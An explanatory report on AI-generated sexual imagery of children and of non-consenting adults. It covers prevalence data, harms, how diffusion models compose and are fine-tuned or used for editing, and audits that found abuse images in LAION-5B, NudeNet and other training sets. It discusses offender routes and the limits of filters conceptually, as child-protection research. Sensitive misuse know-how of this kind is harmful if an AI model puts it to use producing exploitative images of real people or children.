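# AI-generated exploitative imagery and consent: training data, outputs and safeguards

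## The material, the people harmed and the systems that make it

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, video or sound from patterns in their training data. Some people use these systems to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and some use them to make sexual images of children. The practice is older than the current tools. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its account in December 2017, when Reddit users made nude pictures of female celebrities with face-swapping software. That took technical skill, and the results were uneven. Now someone with no technical skill can turn a single photograph of a person into a nude image within minutes.

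### What the terms cover, and whose consent counts

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It includes private photographs posted by a former partner and pictures fabricated with software. Ding and colleagues extend their own term to extorting money by threatening to make or share such images, since an extortionist may never need to publish anything.

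Whether a picture is NCII depends on what the person in it agreed to, which cannot be determined from the picture alone. The same image may be harmless between two partners and abusive on a public website. Agreeing to one use of an image also does not mean agreeing to others. Someone who posts a holiday photograph has not agreed to a nude version of it, and someone who gives a partner a picture has not agreed to its publication.

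Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), by contrast, is sexual imagery of anyone under 18, whether a camera or a computer produced it, and consent cannot excuse it because a child cannot give consent. A picture that a fifteen-year-old took and sent willingly is still CSAM. So is a generated picture of a child who does not exist, at least under British law and according to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026). A fake nude of a real schoolgirl meets both definitions, and the stricter rule applies. The older names for both kinds of material are going out of use because, as Ding and colleagues note, campaigners object that the word "pornography" implies a consent that nobody gave.

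Two groups of people have a claim to be asked for consent. A *data subject* is someone whose image or other personal data is in a model's training data. A *depicted person* is a real, identifiable person whom a generated image appears to show. The question of consent arises for data subjects when a developer collects their pictures, usually without their knowledge, and for depicted people each time someone generates an image of them. The groups overlap, but a woman can become a depicted person even if no developer ever had her photograph, because the person who targets her can supply it. Conversely, a data subject's pictures may have helped a model learn what bodies look like even if no output ever identifies that person.

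Most of the material consists of still images and video, but some includes voices or sexual text. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and work to remove it. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes abuse videos with an apparently cloned voiceover. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports companion sites that offer explicit conversations with simulated child characters and generate images alongside the chat.

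### How much there is, and how many people it reaches

In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Analysts found these 4,586 still images and 3,443 videos through 491 reports. "Realistic" is a legal threshold here. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that British law treats a generated image as a photograph if nobody could tell the two apart. Analysts counted another 82 items, such as cartoons and drawings, separately.

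This is a count of files, and one child may appear in many of them. It includes only what IWF analysts could see and recognise. They cannot see what offenders keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks. They record an item as AI-generated only when its source or its metadata (the technical information stored with a file) shows that it is, so the most convincing fakes may well be counted as ordinary photographs. The count excludes images of adults.

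The 2025 total was 14% above that of 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), but the increase was entirely in video. The IWF gives a two-year total of 15,036, with only 13 videos in 2024. That leaves roughly 7,000 stills for 2024, so the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose from 13 to thousands. The charity says that several freely available video models came out during 2025 and that makers may have switched to them. It adds that the figures also depend on where its analysts look.

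The number of stills then rose again, with the IWF assessing 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). But 2025 was a low year for stills, and the half-year figure is slightly below the total for 2024. AI-generated images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025. Of the AI-generated videos, however, 65% fell into the most severe of three legal categories, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

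Surveys come closer to the number of people affected. The largest recent one for children is a joint study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL. Interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries, using household samples that covered nearly all of each country. UNICEF estimates that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, a projection the researchers made by applying each national rate to population and internet-use figures. In the worst-affected countries the rate was about 1 in 25, or some 40 children in a sample of 1,000. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of more than a percentage point either way, and children who never learned of an image could not report it.

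In Australia, Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026 for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*. They found that 6.4% said someone had shared sexual images of them without consent before they turned 18, and 26% of that group said AI was involved. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.7% of all respondents. The 26% figure is based on only about 120 people, and its confidence interval runs from 17% to 35%. It also covers any use of AI, including a changed voice or a chatbot, not just fabricated images. However, the researchers counted every "don't know" as a no, which lowers the estimate.

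Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated abuse disproportionately targeted boys, but their figures on image sharing don't support so strong a claim. Among respondents whose images someone had shared, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls reported AI involvement. But girls were more likely to have had their images shared in the first place, so the rates among all boys and all girls were about 1.9% and 1.5%, a gap too small to establish with a sample of this size. These similar rates still differ greatly from the IWF's files, where 97% of the AI-generated images for which analysts recorded the subject's sex show girls. This is probably because the IWF sees what offenders publish and trade, whereas teenagers also report what happens to them in private, including sexual extortion, which the charity says particularly targets teenage boys.

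Children's own requests for help have also increased. Report Remove, a British service that lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake. It received 397 such reports in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Both figures include imagery edited without AI. The service has asked about fake imagery only since 2025, so part of the rise may reflect growing awareness of the question.

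The broadest evidence on adults is older. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in 10 countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes and 1.8% admitted to some form of perpetration. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises a later survey of over 7,000 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, in which 3.2% reported making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. The two surveys covered different sets of countries, so their results cannot be read as a trend. People in public-facing jobs may be targeted more often. In a survey of over 640 women in such roles, reported by Euronews (2026), 6% had been subject to deepfakes or manipulated imagery, though not all of it was necessarily sexual.

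### What it does to victims

Victims' accounts agree most strongly on the loss of control. Afrooz Kaviani Johnson, a child protection specialist at UNICEF, told the news agency IPS that children who discover such an image feel acute distress and fear, then shame, and a sense that their identity is no longer theirs. Ding and colleagues cite research on psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm among adults, and on women who withdraw from online life for fear of harassment. These harms don't depend on viewers believing the image is a photograph. Ding and colleagues point out that the crude face-swaps of the 2010s already did serious harm.

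Image generators also add to the harm suffered by survivors of photographed abuse. The IWF follows the case of a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and the pictures still circulate. Offenders have trained models on them and offered the models as free downloads, so anyone can generate scenes of abuse that never took place. She is both a data subject and a depicted person, and consented to neither. Nobody has measured well how common the resulting distress is. The IWF relies on a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in which nearly 70% of survivors described constant fear that someone who had seen their images would recognise them, and 30% said this had happened. The survey predates image generators, but the survivors' fear comes from the endless circulation of their images, and new images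 can only add to it.

Some people argue that wholly synthetic CSAM has no victim, or that it might substitute for material showing real abuse. The IWF replies that no evidence supports a protective effect. It cites a Finnish survey of CSAM users in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing the material had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had then sought it. These figures are alarming but fall short of proof, because the respondents were volunteers, the survey dates from 2021, and there was no comparison group. Two other replies are stronger. Many of the models behind "synthetic" images draw on pictures of real children, and every realistic fake takes up time that investigators could have spent finding a child in danger.

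### How an image generator works

A developer begins with a training set, a very large collection of captioned images. Most come from the web, where the text somebody attached to a picture serves as its caption. A text encoder converts each caption into long lists of numbers, and phrases with related meanings get similar numbers. This is why a generator can respond sensibly to a sentence that isn't in its training set.

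The main network has a single task, which is to remove noise. During training, a program takes an image and mixes random speckle into it:

noisy image = √a × original image + √(1 − a) × noise

The value *a* runs from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (only noise). The network estimates the noise from the noisy image, the value of *a* and the numbers for the caption. The program calculates the error as the average squared difference between this estimate and the noise it actually added, then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network's estimates reflect regularities in the pictures, such as the shape of a hand or the colours that tend to go with the word "beach".

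To generate a picture, the program runs the same process without an original. It starts from pure noise and a user's prompt, a written description of the picture wanted. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and these steps repeat, often a few dozen times, until a picture is left. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Engineers call a system that works this way a diffusion model. Video generators apply the idea to a series of frames, and some recent chatbots use another design that builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model extends a sentence. All of these systems depend on training pictures and can combine concepts they learned separately.

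To edit a photograph, the user uploads it with an instruction. The system keeps much of the photograph, typically the face and the background, and generates whatever the instruction changes. Nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into nude or sexual images, work this way. The photograph holds no information about the body under the clothes, so the tool generates an invented one based on pictures of other people. Ding and colleagues mention an early app of this kind that could not produce images of men because its developer had trained it only on images of women.

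### Weights, access and the two basic checks

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters or *weights*. The file does not store the training images as pictures, although a model can sometimes reproduce an image that appeared many times in its training set. Deleting an image from the set after training does not change the weights. To change what the model can do, someone has to train it again or alter the weights directly.

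*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. It can adapt a model to a company's house style or to one person's face. A common method keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file, which requires only a few pictures and an ordinary home computer. In December 2025, IWF analysts counted 202 custom models for making CSAM on one dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

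Who can do this depends on how the developer releases the model. Users reach a *hosted model* only through the developer's service, where the developer can refuse requests, inspect results and keep records of both. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run it privately and alter it, which makes the developer's checks optional. The IWF calls open models the tool of choice for offenders who make CSAM, and its analysts have seen warnings on dark-web forums to avoid hosted services for fear of identification. Record-keeping evidently deters that group, but the case of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, showed that it does not deter everyone.

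Most of the checks rest on two techniques. One is the *classifier*, a model that gives a text or an image a label or a score, such as the probability that a picture is sexual. Developers can run a classifier on a training set, incoming prompts or finished images, and they must choose the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold blocks more abusive images but also more harmless ones. Across a billion harmless images from the web, a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand will flag a million. A classifier can estimate nudity or apparent age, but it cannot detect whether the people shown consented, because that information is not in the pixels.

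A *perceptual hash* is a short fingerprint of an image. A simple version shrinks the picture to a tiny grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour, as a string of perhaps 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy's fingerprint will differ from the original's in a few places, while an unrelated picture's will differ in about half, so a platform can find copies by counting the differences. The platform needs only the list of fingerprints, not the illegal images themselves. The IWF puts realistic AI-generated CSAM on its hash list alongside photographs. But the method recognises only images that somebody has already found, and a generator can produce new ones faster than analysts can list them.

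## How a model can depict what it was never shown

A developer could delete every abuse image from a training set and still produce a model that can generate them. Image generators can combine concepts learned from separate pictures, which researchers call compositional generalisation, or *composition*. A model can therefore gain the ability to generate abuse images from ordinary photographs of children and lawful sexual images of adults.

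### An octopus in outer space

An image generator can draw an octopus in outer space, though nobody has photographed one. This counts as composition only if the training set contains no such picture, and developers rarely publish their training sets. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) therefore used a model trained on a known collection of 50 million Flickr images and searched the captions. The search found a cat eating sushi, in a mural, so even a scene that seems new may be in the training data. It found no match for an octopus flying through outer space or a cow jumping over a candlestick, yet the model produced at least some plausible pictures of such scenes. A keyword search can miss a badly captioned image, and Bradley calls the evidence preliminary.

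Bradley's explanation starts from the noise estimates that the network makes at each step. Suppose the estimate for one part of the picture depends only on that part and on the word that governs it. The network can then draw the octopus much as it would in an aquarium, and the stars as it would in any night sky. In terms of probabilities:

p(picture | octopus, space) = p(octopus area | octopus) × p(sky area | space) × p(remaining area)

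A network can learn each factor on the right from pictures that show only one of the two concepts. Bradley proves that the probabilities split this way exactly when the noise estimates are local in the sense just described.

Real requests are seldom this simple. The word "watercolour" affects every part of a picture, so any separation between style and subject has to exist in the numbers the network computes along the way. Bradley found partial signs of this in a widely used generator, where the internal activity for two concepts of the same kind, such as two animals, was more alike than the activity for an animal and an art style. Sexual content is also one of these harder cases, because it changes how a person looks instead of adding an object beside them, so the formula applies to it only loosely.

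### When composition succeeds

Models don't always learn to combine familiar elements into new scenes. Bradley trained three models on the same simple scenes of one to three objects, changing only how the labels described the objects' positions, then asked for more objects. One model could place seven, while the others could place no more than two or three. When Bradley rebuilt one of the failing models so that each patch of the picture depended only on nearby labels, it could place nine.

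Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide the most controlled evidence in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained small models from scratch on computer-drawn shapes so that they could control which combinations each model saw. Models that had seen about a third of the possible pairings of four shapes and eight colours got the shape right in 93% of unseen pairings and the colour right in 94%. Models trained on three-quarters of the pairings got both right every time. Some other skills combined badly. When the researchers paired shape with number of objects, the models often drew objects that touched and merged, even after training on most of the pairings.

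The variety of the training images mattered more than their number. With the total number of images roughly constant, models trained on each shape in only two colours got about 40% of new shape-colour pairings right, while those trained on each shape in six or more colours got all of them right. Adding more copies of familiar pairings brought no consistent gain. The models were also much worse at going beyond the range of values in their training data than at recombining those values. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw one of 24 pixels but not one of 27.

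The text encoder can also cause a failure. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chair shaped like an avocado, which a model may fail to draw if its encoder doesn't represent the two concepts separately.

These are toy experiments, and Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their results carry over to photographs. If they do carry over, web data is close to ideal for composition, since it shows people of all ages in many settings, poses and clothes. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) similarly suggests that large models may already hold so many basic concepts that many requests that seem new are new combinations of concepts the model already has.

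Composition can be dangerous even when it is unreliable. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's security by how many attempts a user needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A model that gets a combination right only one time in ten is more likely than not to do so within seven attempts, so that failure rate would hardly stop a determined offender.

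### From harmless concepts to abuse

Creţu and colleagues point out that CSAM combines two concepts, a child and sexually explicit conduct, and that a developer who removes only the abuse images leaves both in the training set. To prevent a model from combining them, the developer has to remove at least one concept entirely, which is the idea behind concept filtering.

Researchers cannot lawfully test whether composition can produce CSAM by trying to generate it. Creţu and colleagues instead used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, because glasses also change how a person looks. They acknowledge that abuse imagery is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ between the two. The case that composition can produce CSAM therefore rests on indirect evidence from experiments with harmless concepts, the way the models work, and what investigators find in circulation.

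The last of these is hard to interpret. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the American child-protection charity Thorn, examines one older open-weight model that offenders favoured. It identifies two separate risks in the model's training data, the presence of abuse images and the mixture of adult sexual images with ordinary pictures of children. Because the model learned from both, it is impossible to tell from its outputs how much each contributed.

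### Requests to an unmodified model

The simplest way to make an abusive image is to ask an unmodified model for one. Whether this works depends on which concepts the model learned from its training data and how well it combines them. This bypasses the consent of the people whose pictures were used to train it. They may include parents who posted family photographs and adult performers who agreed to the publication of their images but not to this use.

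It also bypasses the consent of a depicted person if the model can already reproduce that person's face. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images this takes. They chose celebrities and politicians who appeared in the training data from a handful of times to many thousands, generated 1,000 pictures of each, and looked for the point at which the likeness improved sharply. For faces and artistic styles in three older open-weight models, that point lay between 200 and 600 images. They compared different people because retraining models to test a single person would cost an estimated $10 million. Newer models may need fewer images. Still, few private people have hundreds of captioned photographs on the web, so a request that only names one will usually produce an image that doesn't look like them.

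Developers have more chances to intervene here than on the other routes. They can filter the training data or remove a concept from the trained model, and if they host the model themselves, they can also check each request and each finished picture.

### Models altered by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets someone add what the original training set lacked. Creţu and colleagues showed this with a cartoon creature that first appeared after the developer had trained the model. No description they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the creature, it drew the creature wearing glasses in more than 80 of 100 attempts. The model had learned the new concept and could combine it with one from its original training. So even a perfect filter on the original data cannot stop someone who has the model's weights and the missing pictures from adding the concept later.

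The same technique can add a particular person. In another test, Creţu and colleagues used photographs of three child actors who had become famous too recently for the models to know them. They adapted models trained on unfiltered data and models whose developers had filtered out most images of children, then asked raters whether the harmless images these models produced resembled the right child. Filtering made no significant difference. With only five raters and few images, the test could have missed a small effect, but the result makes sense because the likeness came from the added photographs.

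Fine-tuning a model on added pictures bypasses the consent of everyone in them. Some are survivors whose abuse images offenders reuse. Others have public careers, such as the child actors, influencers and young sports stars whose likenesses IWF analysts found among the custom models on one forum. For open-weight models, the main safeguards are the decision whether to release the weights and the rules of the sites that host altered models. Companies that offer fine-tuning on models they host can inspect the pictures customers upload.

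### Editing a real person's photograph

Editing matters most for NCII because it works on people who aren't famous and takes no skill. The face comes from the uploaded photograph, so the model's weights need not contain anything about the person shown. Removing every picture of that person from the training set would very slightly reduce the model's general knowledge of faces, but anyone who uploaded their photograph would get the same result. Opting out of training data therefore doesn't protect anyone from editing, though it might protect a celebrity from requests that use only a name.

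*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed who was at risk. Early misuse of open-weight image models centred on celebrities. Within months, new software for personalising models and editing pictures needed only a few social media, family or school photographs, so anyone with even a slight online presence became a possible target. People with no online presence can be targeted too, as Thorn cites an American investigation in which the source images included footage of children going about their day in public. Users do not need a specialised nudification tool either, since Ding and colleagues cite reporting that people have used general-purpose chatbots to reduce women's clothing in photographs to bikinis.

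The depicted person's consent matters most here, and that person may never learn of the image. The people whose nude pictures the model learned from didn't agree to this use either. An early app that could not undress men showed that these training pictures affect the result. A developer could therefore weaken a model's ability to undress people in photos by keeping all nudity out of the training data, although removing one individual's pictures achieves nothing.

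Some real-world evidence supports this. Kamachee and colleagues attribute most AI-generated NCII to a few open-weight models trained on web data that included sexual images. They know of no successful large-scale use of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to make such images of individuals, and OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of the model's training data. But OpenAI also kept the weights private and checked both requests and outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cleaner data.

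Unlike a service that works from text alone, a hosted editing service can check the uploaded photograph together with the instruction and the result, and it can block any request to undress someone.

### What abuse images in the training data add

If ordinary pictures can supply the capability, it is unclear how much abuse images in a training set add to it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) investigates how far such images had played a part in training. Thiel, at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to images, parts of which were used to train a popular series of open-weight models. The search found abuse images but could not show how they had affected the models.

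404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* quotes Thiel's judgement that the amount found does not necessarily mean that the images "drastically" influence a model's output beyond its ability to combine sexual activity and children, but that they probably have some influence. This is an inference, though a reasonable one. The suspected images that Thiel found made up less than one in a million of the dataset's links. But they show the combination directly, so a model that learned from them would depend less on combining separate concepts.

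Verma and colleagues' threshold of a few hundred images cannot settle the question, because it applies to recognisable faces and artistic styles, not to a broad category of scene. The direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes abuse images, then compare what they generate. Both steps would be illegal for almost any researcher.

Thiel's concern about repeated images has firmer support. The dataset contained identical copies of some abuse images, and earlier research had found that a model is more likely to reproduce training images that are duplicated. The model could therefore recreate a real child's abuse, which it would not do by combining harmless photographs. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, accordingly count training on abuse images as a harm to real children, separate from the editing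 of their photographs. That harm does not depend on how much the images improve the model.

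## What has been found in training data

Abuse images got into LAION-5B because developers use programs to gather and sort pictures from the open web for collections of that size, and people look at only a small fraction of them. Audits of such collections have found illegal images of child abuse, intimate images of adults who never agreed to this use, and ordinary photographs of people whom nobody asked for consent. Each raises a different problem, and a method that finds abuse images may not address the other two.

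### How a web-scale image set is built

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how curators built DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images released in 2023. They started with Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages in bulk and makes the copies available. From copies made between 2014 and 2022, they extracted each image's address and its alt text, the short description that a website attaches for people who cannot see the picture, and used this text as the caption. They downloaded 16.8 billion images, ran automatic filters to discard sexual or offensive material, used a face detector to mark where faces appeared, and removed images that also occur in the tests researchers use to evaluate models.

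LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, had built LAION-5B from the same source a year earlier. Alt text is often a poor caption, so LAION used an existing model to turn each picture and its text into lists of numbers, and discarded pairs whose lists were too far apart. It tried to remove illegal images with a keyword-based filter. Another program estimated the probability that each picture was sexual. LAION kept many sexual pictures and published the estimate beside each link, so that people training models could decide what to leave out.

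Both groups published lists of links to images, and developers run a script to download whatever is at each address. Because the curators never distribute the images themselves, they can disclaim responsibility for them. Hong and colleagues report that when someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION author replied that the website hosting them was responsible because the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

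Links also stop working. In April 2025, 21.4% of the links in a random sample of CommonPool failed, although all had worked two years earlier. Developers who download from the same list at different times therefore train on different pictures, and a later auditor cannot see everything they downloaded.

### The audit of LAION-5B

Thiel's audit began in September 2023, after another researcher noticed captions that seemed to describe child abuse. American law does not let researchers search for and view such images, so Thiel needed a method that didn't require anyone at Stanford to see them. He described the method in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

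Thiel selected the entries that LAION's program had rated most likely to be sexual and sent their URLs to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetched each picture and compared its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such material, then confirmed or rejected the matches Thiel sent them.

Thiel then used the lists of numbers that represent each picture's content to find entries similar to the confirmed matches, which gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send through PhotoDNA. A classifier made by Thorn scored images that matched no known hash, and the Canadian analysts checked the highest-scoring ones. Finally, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse online, supplied cryptographic hashes. These change completely if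 a single bit of the file changes, so they find only exact copies, but Thiel could compare millions of them without fetching any pictures.

The search found 3,226 suspected items, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* lists mainstream social media and popular adult video sites among the sources of the images.

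Thiel's report called the total "inherently a significant undercount", a passage reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The report gave four reasons. Lists of known abuse images are incomplete. Many pictures had gone offline, including about 30% of those Thiel tried to check. Stanford had no access to the pictures LAION had originally processed. Classifiers for sexual content make mistakes, so some abuse images probably never entered the search. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the audit found, but called this a gut feeling.

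### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It could not safely release a clean version by deleting only the links to abuse images, because anyone could have found those links by comparing the old list with the new one.

LAION (2024) solved this by deleting tens of millions of other entries at the same time. It released two versions in August 2024. For the first, it removed about 65 million entries that combined a very high score for sexual content with suspicious words in the caption. For the second, it removed 176 million, including most of the sexual images. To find the abuse images, it compared hashes it had calculated in early 2023 with lists from the IWF, the Canadian Centre and Thiel, and it removed 2,236 matching links without having to open any of them.

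LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to potential CSAM known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. That claim is reasonable. LAION also argues that the figure refutes estimates of many thousands, but this does not follow, because the figure excludes images that nobody had yet reported. LAION also used exact hashes, which miss resized or recompressed copies.

According to LAION's breakdown, the two charities' 16.2 million hashes produced at most 1,147 matches. At least 1,089 of the 2,236 items LAION removed therefore matched only Thiel's list of 3,114 hashes. Some of those suspected items may not be abuse images, but if most are, exact matching against the charities' lists alone would have missed nearly half of what LAION removed.

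Cleaning the list did not change the models that developers had already trained. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models, and that people had probably built thousands of variants on one early version alone. That version's training data had included pictures of children and entries that LAION's program rated as almost certainly sexual. The company behind the wider series replied that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset, and that another company had released the early version.

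Thiel's report recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on that version unless somebody had added safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company that released the version removed it from Hugging Face, a major site for sharing models, at about the time the cleaned dataset appeared. The removal made the model harder to find but did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

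### Abuse images in a dataset built for detection

Thiel had scanned only LAION-5B, so other public collections could have contained similar material. In October 2025 an audit found some in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train classifiers to detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected were abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed victims identified by the authorities or already known to the charity.

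That is about one image in a thousand, compared with less than one in a million for LAION-5B. The comparison is rough, because the Canadian analysts reviewed images by hand and counted a broader category of material. But a collection of mostly nude pictures, gathered from social media, image hosts and adult sites, will contain a far higher share of abuse images than a general sample of the web. This count is also a minimum, because the analysts did not look for abuse images that were new to them.

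NudeNet had been available for download since 2019, and the charity found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Its staff reviewed 50 of these projects and found that 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier. Some software that developers use to keep sexual images out of training sets and outputs may therefore have been trained on pictures of abused children. Such a classifier cannot generate images, so it causes a different harm from a generator trained on the same pictures. But the researchers who used the images had still copied and processed pictures of victims without knowing it. The site that distributed the dataset removed the pictures only after the charity complained.

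### What companies report finding

In January 2026 a Bloomberg investigation, republished as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), revealed that Amazon had reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images to NCMEC the year before. Amazon had found them by scanning material gathered to train AI models, and said it had removed them before training. The figure, the largest in this area, turned out to be mostly wrong.

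NCMEC's reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which a company may tick for an AI-generated image, a user's request for one or a photograph in a training set. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how journalists and legislators misread 380,000 Amazon reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon says that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

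In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had reported 1,098,047 items in 2025. After people reviewed them, it confirmed 4,376 as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and classed 99.60% as false positives. Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for how closely two hashes had to match.

A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning a training set, because losing a million harmless pictures matters little to a developer that has billions, while missing one abuse image is serious. It makes much less sense for reports to investigators. NCMEC complained that it could not act on any of the reports because Amazon had not said where the images came from or who had posted them. If an image is still online, a hotline needs its address to get it removed.

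Amazon has since retracted the false reports and supplied the source addresses it had for the confirmed images. By August 2026, Amazon staff were checking matches before reporting them and including the source addresses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

Besides Amazon's reports, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists more than 12,000 reports in 2025 of CSAM that other companies said they had found in training data. That is more than Amazon's confirmed total, but NCMEC does not name the companies or state how many of these reports proved correct. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found potential CSAM when scanning their training data and had reported it. Meta and Anthropic said they also scan. Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data, while Meta would not comment on whether it had found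 any.

These reports show that abuse images still turn up in material gathered for training, years after the LAION audit, and that some companies look for them before training, which LAION did not do effectively. The reports do not show how many previously unidentified images get through.

### Intimate images of adults

Thiel also came across many intimate pictures apparently published without the subject's consent. He told Hendrix that a nude mirror selfie has no place in a training set, and that most people in such pictures had not wanted them distributed. He gave no count, and his method could not have produced one, because a picture does not show whether the adult in it consented. His report noted that the law on such images differs from country to country.

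Neither LAION nor Amazon set out to find images published without consent. LAION's stricter version leaves out most sexual images, including many intimate pictures, whether or not their subjects consented. The other version keeps many of them. Neither a program nor a viewer can always tell whether the person in a nude selfie is 17 or 19, so some of these intimate pictures may be CSAM that is not on any list of known material.

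### Ordinary photographs

Most people in training sets are there because of unremarkable pictures, which raise a question of privacy whatever a model later produces.

In 2024 the campaign group Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to photographs that might reveal private information about children, none of which contained abuse. LAION says it could confirm private information in only some of them but removed every link that matched. The photographs came from a search for examples, so the total can't be estimated from them. Removing a link also leaves the picture on the web, where other crawlers can collect it.

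Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool more systematically. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries, used software to flag possible personal information and checked the results by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. They also matched 168 CVs to real people online, and estimate that the full set holds at least 136,000 such CVs.

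CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by having the download script blur every face their detector marked. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed faces in at least 100 million images. They found 139 pictures that showed a face and had a caption giving the person's name with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and 20 of these had no blurring. Anyone downloading the set can also switch the blurring off.

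Researchers examined all 315 sampled images from websites certified as complying with American rules on children's privacy, and found a child's face in fourteen. Extrapolating gives about 14,000 such images in the full set, though the estimate is rough because the count is so small. It also covers only 52 websites, and most photographs of children are presumably on other sites, such as family blogs, school pages and news sites.

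Several of these pictures were on the web with somebody's agreement. A student had sent a photograph to a news site for an article about an LGBTQ event, and parents may have approved the pictures of their children in news stories. Hong and colleagues separate the person in a picture from its copyright owner, its uploader and the website that hosts it. The owner, uploader or website may have permitted publication without asking the person pictured, and none of them had agreed to AI training or been asked to. Most of the CVs with a date in an archive were online before 2022, when few people had heard of image generators.

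Some websites have since tried to block downloads of their images. Of the CommonPool links that failed, 19.0% failed because the server denied access. Some of those pictures still opened normally in a browser, so the servers had apparently recognised and blocked the download script. Earlier users of CommonPool's list of links had already downloaded the same pictures.

### What undisclosed training sets leave unknown

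Outsiders could audit LAION-5B, NudeNet and CommonPool because their makers published them. Most companies do not disclose what they train on. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other generative models had the same problem to varying degrees. He warned against blaming open datasets for it, since openness was the only reason anyone could find it.

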